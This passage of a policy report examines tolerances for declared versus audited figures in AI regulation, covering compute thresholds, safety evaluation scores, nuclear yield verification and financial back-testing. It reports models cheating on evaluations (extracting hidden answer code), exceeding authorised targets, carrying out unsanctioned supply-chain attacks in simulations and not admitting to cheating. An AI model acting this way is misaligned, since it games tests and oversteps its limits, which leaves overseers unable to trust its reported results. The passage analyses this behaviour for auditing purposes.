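Suppose, for example, that the uncorrected method gives twice the true yield, and the analysts remove half of that bias on the logarithmic scale. Their estimates will still be 1.41 times the true yield, so a legal test of 150 kilotons will typically be estimated at 212. With a random error of 0.35, the estimate will exceed the limit 84% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with the full correction.

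From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests did when measured the same way. If a country tests right at the limit, roughly half of its tests will measure slightly above it. All the estimates were within the range expected if neither side had ever exceeded 150 kilotons.

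Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to allow for the geology. But these sources overlap. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Evernden took part in three of its workshops, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the test sites. The best support comes from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union. It was among the first to study the whole distribution of Soviet yields, and it too found them consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

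The mistake was to build caution into the estimate. If the analysts had reported their best estimate and its uncertainty, politicians who wanted to be suspicious would have had to do so openly, by picking a low trigger. A compute auditor who assumes a high utilisation "to be safe" repeats the Air Force advisers' mistake. It is better to use the most likely utilisation and let the regulator decide how many false alarms to accept.

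### Calibration and on-site measurement

The treaty provided a way to correct the bias. After ratification, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, so that each could adjust its formula for the other's rock. But the Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990, partly because senators doubted that the US could measure Soviet yields. The exchange that would have eased those doubts did not take place until June 1988, and even then the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other supplied.

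The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected the system to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

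In 1988 the two countries tested their methods together in the Joint Verification Experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) describes these as a way for nuclear experts to assess, before ratification, how well they could measure yields. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave about 155 to 163 kilotons for an American bomb, which was above the limit. US officials said the true yield was clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, which used a kind of equipment the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

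With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as about 125, so it did not prove that the US had cheated. The US was now asking for the same allowance for measurement error that it had refused to make for Soviet tests with similar readings.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could match the factor of 1.3 without foreign staff at every test, if the two sides calibrated the sites and combined several types of seismic wave. If each of n independent methods has an uncertainty factor F, the factor for all of them together is

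F^(1/√n)

Averaging two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and averaging three reduces it to 1.5. The rest of the improvement has to come from calibration, because averaging does not remove a shared bias. Later evidence gave this limited support. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests, and for the four that a Norwegian station had also recorded, the seismic estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields.

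For compute, the equivalent of a calibration test would be a training run whose total both sides know. A regulator could ask each large developer to log one medium-sized run completely and have the auditor estimate its compute from outside with the usual methods. Comparing the two totals would show how biased those methods are for that developer's chips and software. It would be wise to do this before any dispute, since the superpowers compared their instruments only seven years after the accusations began.

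### FLOP limits in proposed AI treaties

Some researchers want a treaty that limits training compute the way the 1974 treaty limits yields. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft's limits are far below those in existing laws.

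| Training compute | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | Banned |

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for a numerical cap, but in that passage they do not mention the allowance for slight breaches. The articles that define FLOP and set the limits also contain no tolerance for measurement error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities and calls for more work on them, but proposes no margin.

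Other proposals seem to have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and sorts their enforcement measures into categories, from resident inspectors to remote kill switches, but none of the categories is a margin of error.

For declared runs, the omission may not matter much. The draft requires a developer to hand over all its training code and data before a monitored run begins, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. With that access, they could calculate the run's total compute very accurately. If they had only a forecast with an error of 0.15, they could add a guard band by approving only plans of up to 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would make them 95% sure the run would stay below 10^24.

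The definition of an operation could cause more trouble. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit numbers. But their wording, operations "done", literally includes recomputation. A model that needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP would then be legal if the developer stored its intermediate results, but illegal, at about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, if the developer recalculated them all to save memory.

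Small overruns arguably matter little. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals just under three months of algorithmic progress. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned similarly about a single oversized test. A compute treaty would still need an agreed tolerance, because without one each side could decide for itself what the other's overruns meant.

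The draft also limits capacity by requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at peak speed. The run would take five years at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, or one year at peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic. An inspector who relies on this rule does not have to estimate utilisation, although MIRI admits that clusters this small are probably impossible to monitor reliably.

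Hidden data centres are a larger problem than inaccurate declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a treaty's threshold falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, and could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The IAEA checks separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A tolerance for the gap between declared and audited compute can help only with correctness, because an undeclared data centre has no declared value to compare.

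## When the declared figure is a safety test result

Developers also declare how their models perform in safety tests, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack or goes beyond its instructions. A training run takes a definite number of operations once the parties agree on what to count, even if nobody measures it exactly. A test score has no such true value until someone specifies the questions, the software around the model, the effort the model may use and the rules for scoring. A developer and an auditor who make different choices can report very different scores without either making a mistake.

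### Luck in the choice of questions

Even testers who agree on everything else will get different scores if they draw different questions. If the model can answer a share p of all suitable questions, and a test contains n of them chosen independently, the standard error of the score is

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

If a model succeeds half the time on a test of 100 questions, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. At the 95% level, the two scores can differ by about 14 points (1.96 × 7.1) by chance alone.

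| Questions in each test | Chance difference at 50% success | Chance difference at 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 300 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 3 points |

Real tests are often at the small end of this range. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 38% on the main set of 290 problems, with a standard error of 3 points, and 19% on the 48 hardest, with a standard error of 6 points.

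The auditor can remove chance differences due to the choice of questions by reusing the developer's. Any remaining difference must come from randomness in the model's answers or from the test conditions, so the tolerance can be tighter. But the model may have seen those questions in training, and only new ones would reveal that. An auditor with enough time could use the developer's questions to check the reported result and new ones to check whether it holds more widely.

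The questions can also be faulty. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12 in June 2026, which together made up 42% of the collection. An auditor who used the corrected version could get a different score from the one a developer had honestly declared on the old version.

### Rare failures

Many safety figures are small failure rates, and a percentage tolerance works badly for these. Suppose a developer declares that its model fails 0.1% of the time, and an auditor sees 5 failures in 1,000 trials. If the declared rate is right, the auditor should expect one failure on average and has only about a 0.4% chance of seeing five or more, so the auditor has good reason to doubt the rate. Two failures would be twice the declared rate, but at least two would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

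| Trials | Failures expected at 0.1% | Failures seen | Gap | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.3% |

A tenfold gap after 100 trials is much weaker evidence than a twofold gap after 10,000, so no single ratio can serve as a review trigger. A tolerance in percentage points is no better, because a band of plus or minus 2 points would accept a true failure rate of 2.1% when the developer had declared 0.1%, or 21 times as many failures. The regulator can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate, as in the compute calculation, and use the number of trials to work out how many failures should trigger a review. For a declared rate of 0.1%, 1,000 trials and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, four failures should trigger a review.

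This rule is fair to honest developers, but a small audit can still easily miss a false figure. An auditor would need roughly 13,000 trials to have a 90% chance of catching a developer whose true rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. That many trials is feasible for short questions and answers, but not for tasks that take a model hours.

A declared failure rate of zero is also a problem, because a single failure in the audit makes the relative gap infinite. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000, so a declared zero means little without the number of trials.

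Other tests of the same two models gave different results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Each test put the models in different situations, so the results need not conflict, but an auditor cannot use one test's result to check a figure declared from another.

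Some real counts are too small to give a precise rate. After a security incident in its cyber testing, AISI reviewed 122 test runs, of which 35 involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The model acted outside the scope of the test in one of those 35, a rate of 2.9% with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 15%. That run contained two separate out-of-scope actions, so counting actions instead of runs would have doubled the figure.

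### When the model cheats

Scoring rules can affect a test result far more than sampling error does. METR (2026), an independent research organisation, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

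Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
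| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The three estimates use the same test runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding loopholes in a test is also a worrying skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

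The problem extends beyond Sol. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Two testers could therefore agree on how to score cheating and still report different scores because one detected more of it. Before comparing scores, a developer and an auditor should exchange records of individual test runs to see which attempts they classified differently.

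### Software and effort

A test also needs software, often called a harness, to pass tasks to the model and carry out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter.

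With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The results also depend on the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
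| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. An auditor therefore needs to know which harness the developer used before applying a fixed correction for effort.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness handicapped its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it can reasonably argue that these settings match how people use its models. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models from different companies, and now publishes both results.

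Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

For a regulator, the right harness depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model cannot do something dangerous, the test should use the settings that bring out the model's best performance, because an attacker can use them too. The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A model that produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 independent attempts.

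#### The o3 dispute

An earlier disagreement involved o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath's problems, but o3 scored around 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI created FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI.

Luck in the choice of questions cannot explain the 15-point gap between the two scores. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thinks OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. For scores of 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.

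Epoch AI suggests that the FrontierMath gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer or tested it on different problems. The model had also changed. According to ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version, the public o3 was tuned for use in products and came in versions with less computing power (Dataconomy, 2025). On the older ARC-AGI-1 test, ARC Prize had measured 76% for the pre-release model with limited compute and 88% without those limits. To tell how much each factor contributed to the FrontierMath gap, anyone outside OpenAI would have to change them one at a time.

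OpenAI had partly disclosed the conditions. BusinessGhana quotes its chief research officer as attributing the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and notes that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. A regulator that accepted only the headline figure as the declared value would have recorded a gap of 0.4, but one that asked for the score under each set of conditions might have found no gap to investigate.

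### Whether outsiders can repeat the test

An auditor can reproduce a score only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) describes how OpenAI changed the declared hallucination rate in its Astra announcement from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, harness and run.

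A few points of noise matter little for a score of 60%, but here a change from 4.2% to 2% halved the failure rate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. With 100 items, the change would have meant about two answers, which could easily be luck, but with 10,000 it would have meant 220, far too many for chance.

A 2026 audit suggests that such omissions are common. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability using only the information released with each claim. The claims came from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Chaudhury scored them on a custom six-field rubric and found that only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack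 of access to the materials needed to repeat the test.

The claims outside the 21% may still be true, and an auditor with confidential access might be able to check them. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and another researcher might have judged the ambiguous claims differently. The sample is also small, so even if the 61 claims were a random selection, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%.

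Mahule found similar results in a larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, which rated 412 claims from developers' model descriptions and published evaluation reports on a three-point scale. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported. The share was lowest for safety claims, at 26.3%. The two studies used different scales and documents, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both suggest that in many disputes over scores, the auditor will be unable to tell whether the developer was wrong.

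### What the proposed assurance levels require

Better access would help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much access an auditor has and how far others can rely on the result. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
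|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Glaring problems, but no intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on logs, documents and interviews, and repeats some of the company's tests | Negligence and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
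| AAL-4 | Checks hardware and tamper-evident logs continuously, using several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

The descriptions of the four levels give no numerical tolerance. At AAL-2 the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's evaluations to check that the company ran them as described, but Brundage and colleagues do not specify how close the new scores must be. One example of an AAL-3 finding is that no undisclosed training run exceeded "the agreed threshold", which leaves the parties to choose the number. The levels indicate how hard it would be to deceive the auditor, but an auditor with excellent access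 can still have a large sampling error. For example, an AAL-4 audit based on 100 questions would be no more precise than an AAL-1 audit based on the same 100.

The levels do help with another source of gaps, because from AAL-2 upwards the auditor verifies that the tested model is the one in use. If someone had done this for o3, the change of model would have been clear from the start. The check also needs repeating. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates tests of a model's behaviour as the kind of audit evidence that goes out of date fastest, because models and methods of attacking them keep changing.

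### A numerical band or a change of conclusion

The alternative to a numerical band is to ask whether the auditor's result would change the safety conclusion. Many developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of danger. If the declared and audited scores fall on the same side of that level, the gap between them may not matter much, as with a compute gap far from a legal threshold. Accountants similarly judge errors by their effect on a reader's decisions.

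The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a policy might require extra safeguards once a model succeeds at 20% of a set of hacking tasks, while the regulator tolerates a difference of 5 percentage points. The developer and the auditor each use 100 tasks.

| Declared score | Audited score | Outside the 5-point band? | Conclusion changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | Yes | No |
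| 18% | 22% | No | Yes |

The case in the bottom row matters more for safety, but the numerical band does not flag it. A difference of 4 points between two tests of this size could easily be due to chance, so the auditor has not shown that the model is above 20%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take a score of 22% on about 1,650 tasks. Until then, the cautious course is to treat the model as if it had reached the 20% level, although the developer will have applied some extra safeguards unnecessarily if the auditor's score was due to chance.

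METR's work shows that a conclusion can hold even when the measurement is very imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR gave a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes, almost a fivefold range, and still judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, despite time horizon estimates ranging from 11.3 to over 270 hours.

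However, the conclusion about Sol is harder to audit than it appears. METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it depends partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

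Some danger levels do not correspond to a score. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity after investigating what the model could do, which included finding and combining flaws in hardened software. An auditor could dispute that judgement, but a numerical tolerance band would not help resolve the dispute.

Relying only on the conclusion also has drawbacks. Developers write most of these danger levels themselves, and a vaguely worded one can fit almost any result. A regulator would also overlook the developer in the top row of the table, whose model succeeded three times as often in the audit as in the developer's own test. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time, so the developer's testing may be poor, and its next model could be much closer to 20%.

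A regulator can use the sampling calculation to decide when to ask for an explanation, and the discrepancy's effect on the conclusion to decide how urgently it needs one. For scores that depend heavily on the test conditions, the developer and the auditor could each report the result under every plausible harness and scoring rule. If the model stays below the danger level in every case, the two parties need not agree on a single figure. If it crosses that level in some cases, they have to settle which conditions best match how people could misuse the model, and a wider tolerance would only hide that disagreement.

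## What follows when a gap exceeds the tolerance

No AI law appears to specify what a regulator should do once a compute gap exceeds the review trigger. Tax inspectors and emissions verifiers ask for an explanation, have mistakes corrected and reserve penalties for more serious cases. A compute review could follow the same steps, with an added early check that both sides counted the same operations.

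### From a question to a penalty

Suppose a developer declares 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and an auditor finds 1.32 × 10^25. The audited figure is 1.65 times the declared one, above the trigger of 1.42 from the earlier examples.

The developer has to explain its figure first, because it holds the records. It says it multiplied its chip-hours by peak speed and by the 36% utilisation in its training plan.

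The two sides then reconcile their definitions. The auditor started from the chips' activity, so the audited value includes 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP of recomputation, which the Commission's rules exclude. The developer left out 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate private synthetic data, which the rules include. After both adjustments, the audited value is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, the declared value is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the gap falls to a factor of 1.11.

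The developer should correct its declaration to include the synthetic data, since leaving it out was an identified mistake. It need not correct the remaining 11%, which nobody can yet explain.

A gap of 1.11 would normally end the review, but the two figures are on opposite sides of the threshold. The regulator therefore inspects the utilisation logs and finds that the chips averaged 44% utilisation. This raises the compute figure for the main run from 8.0 × 10^24 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the logs are accurate to about 5%, the regulator can be 95% confident that the model crossed the threshold, and the developer takes on the extra duties.

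The log-based total is 37% above the original declaration, so the developer also exceeded the Commission's 30% margin. Whether it deserves a fine depends on what it knew. If its engineers had reported 44% before it submitted the declaration, the regulator has good evidence of negligence or worse. If the developer made a reasonable forecast before training and updated it promptly, a fine would be hard to justify.

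| Step | Point to prove | Who should prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a review | The gap exceeds the trigger | Regulator |
| Explanation | How the developer calculated its figure | Developer |
| Reconciliation | The work it left out took place and the rules exclude it | Developer |
| Correction | A specific item is missing or wrong | Regulator, unless the developer reports it |
| Deeper inspection | The documents leave an important question open | Regulator |
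| Sanction | A breach, and intent or negligence | Regulator |

It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof than to place it all on the developer, so that the developer must justify its records and the regulator must support its accusations. The developer has nearly all the evidence, but it cannot easily prove that it did no further training, and the auditor's estimate may be less accurate than the declared figure. Bank supervisors have a good way to stop companies from benefiting when records are missing.

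### The Basel back-test

Banks that trade in financial markets have to hold capital against losses, and some are allowed to calculate the amount with their own models. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Internal models approach* requires these banks to test their models against actual results. For each trading day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and the supervisor counts the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

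An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = 250! / (k! · (250 − k)!) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(250−k)

This gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions and a 6.7% chance of exactly five. The supervisor puts the bank in the green zone for up to four exceptions, the amber zone (often called yellow) for five to nine, and the red zone for ten or more. The next table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Its first column gives the share of days on which losses actually stay within the model's forecast.

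| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off would work well. If the supervisor rejected every model with five or more exceptions, it would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models with only 98% coverage. With a cut-off of ten, it would reject almost no accurate models but accept 78% of models with only 97% coverage. The Basel Committee gives this as its reason for having three zones.

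The amber zone begins where the cumulative probability for an accurate model reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%. Exceptions come in whole numbers, so the false-alarm rate for amber is 10.8% rather than 5%. Over ten separate years, a bank with an accurate model has about a two-in-three chance of leaving the green zone at least once. Real losses also tend to cluster in a crisis, which makes long runs of exceptions more likely than the formula implies.

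#### What happens in each zone

To set a bank's capital requirement, the supervisor multiplies the model's risk figure by a factor that depends on the zone. The factor is 1.50 in green, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across amber, and is 2.00 in red. Five exceptions therefore raise this part of the requirement by about 13%, and ten raise it by a third.

Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days, not the intended 99%. If losses are normally distributed, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, so a 13% increase brings the bank back to the intended standard. When it chose the increases, the Basel Committee also considered that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

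In every zone, the bank must document and explain each exception, even if it has only one. In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information before the supervisor acts, and the presumption that the model is wrong grows with each exception. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the factor and may forbid the bank to use the model.

If a bank cannot calculate its forecast or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing data. A compute regulator could likewise assume that chips ran at peak speed during any hours without logs. If a developer with a true utilisation of 40% lost the logs for 5% of its chip-hours, its counted compute would rise by 7.5%.

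A bank's actual profit or loss includes trades it made during the day, which the morning's forecast is not meant to cover. The bank therefore also calculates a hypothetical result, as if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and the supervisor uses whichever result produces more exceptions. The hypothetical result covers the same positions as the forecast. A compute auditor should likewise reconcile the definitions behind the declared and audited figures before counting errors.

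#### Three zones for compute

A regulator can apply the same probabilities to the size of a single gap, since it cannot count exceptions over 250 training runs. With errors of 0.15 for both the developer and the auditor, 95% of gaps from honest declarations are below 1.42 and 99.99% are below 2.2. Gaps up to 1.42 would be green, those between 1.42 and 2.2 amber, and larger ones red.

An amber result would lead to a request for logs, and a red one to an inspection. A developer that declared half its compute would have a 5% chance of a green result, a 62% chance of amber and a 33% chance of red. One that declared a third of its compute would get a red result 93% of the time.

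The red boundary is much less certain than the 99.99% suggests. It depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a single mistake about definitions can outweigh ordinary measurement error. Honest estimates by different methods have sometimes differed by more than a factor of 2, so a 2.2-fold gap before reconciliation proves very little. The regulator should assign the zone only after both sides agree on what to count.

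The amber penalty also needs changing. A bank that has to hold more capital than necessary loses some profit, but the capital still protects its customers, whereas a fine on an honest developer would protect nobody. The better equivalent is closer monitoring, or a requirement to use the regulator's counting method for the next model. Basel has a similar rule for individual trading desks, which must switch to a standard formula after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level.

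### When a small error matters

Zones sort errors by size alone, but accountants have long known that a small error can matter more than a large one. Many auditors start with a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of an item, such as profit, is not material. Staff of the SEC, the US stock market regulator, accepted this rule as a first step in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) but rejected it as a substitute for considering the circumstances.

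The staff's opening example is a company whose errors raise its reported profit by 4%. Management and the auditor want to leave the errors in because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff reply that management and the auditor may not assume the errors are immaterial for that reason. They ask instead whether a reasonable reader of the accounts would probably care about the error, and they list circumstances that can make even a small error material. It might turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, increase managers' pay or affect compliance with a regulatory requirement.

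The staff do not treat every deliberate error as material, but they regard intent as possible evidence of materiality, because managers who adjust a figure presumably expect the result to matter to readers. They also object to companies keeping their adjustments just below a percentage threshold, which leaves every profit figure "subject to a management-directed margin of misstatement". European lamp makers used the inspector's tolerance in much the same way.

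SAB 99 expresses the SEC staff's views and is not a formal rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts, including its architect Lynn Turner, thought SAB 99 had fared well after 25 years.

#### An understatement of 4% near 10^25

Suppose a developer's final worksheet shows 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and it declares 9.9 × 10^24. The declaration is 4% too low, within both the accountants' 5% and the Commission's 30%, so a regulator that looked only at percentages would ignore the error. Under the reasoning in SAB 99, the error is material because it changes which duties apply, and the worksheet suggests it was deliberate.

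If the developer had forgotten a fine-tuning stage worth 4% of the total, the error would still be material because it would change the model's status. The developer would have to correct the figure and take on the resulting duties, but nothing would suggest fraud. If it had declared 3.84 × 10^25 instead of 4.0 × 10^25, the same 4% gap would not change its duties, and an honest error would need only a correction.

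A 4% difference between the declared value and an auditor's estimate from power readings may only reflect error in the estimate. SEC staff ask whether an error concerns something that can be measured precisely or an estimate, and how imprecise the estimate is. An outside compute estimate that is typically off by 10% or 15% cannot reveal a 4% understatement, so the regulator would need the worksheet, the logs or a witness.

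SEC staff also warn against letting errors cancel out. If a developer omits 10^24 FLOP of data generation and overestimates its main run by the same amount, its total is right but two parts of its documentation are wrong. An auditor who compares only totals will miss both errors, and the developer's declaration for its next model may repeat only one of them, making that total wrong.

Even immaterial errors can break US law, because companies must keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail". To judge whether a company may leave a small error uncorrected, SEC staff consider how significant it is, how it arose, what correcting it would cost and how clear the accounting guidance is. A developer can correct a compute figure in its documentation for almost nothing, so it would seldom have a good reason to leave a known error uncorrected. Its best excuse would be unclear guidance, for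 example on how to count training environments that other models generated.

A test of this kind depends on judgement, so a developer cannot be sure in advance how a regulator will treat a small error, and a developer with good advisers can argue that a large error is harmless. A regulator can limit the uncertainty by stating that an error's small size is no defence if the error changes a model's legal status or if the developer knew about it.

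### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's three main powers as a sequence, each more intrusive than the last and all backed by fines.

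#### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first, which would be a good time to reconcile definitions. A formal request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers reply on its behalf.

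Before the Commission formally requests information, a wrong compute figure is mainly a flaw in the developer's documentation. If the developer repeats the figure in its answer, it has also supplied incorrect information to the Commission, which is a separate ground for a fine.

#### Evaluations

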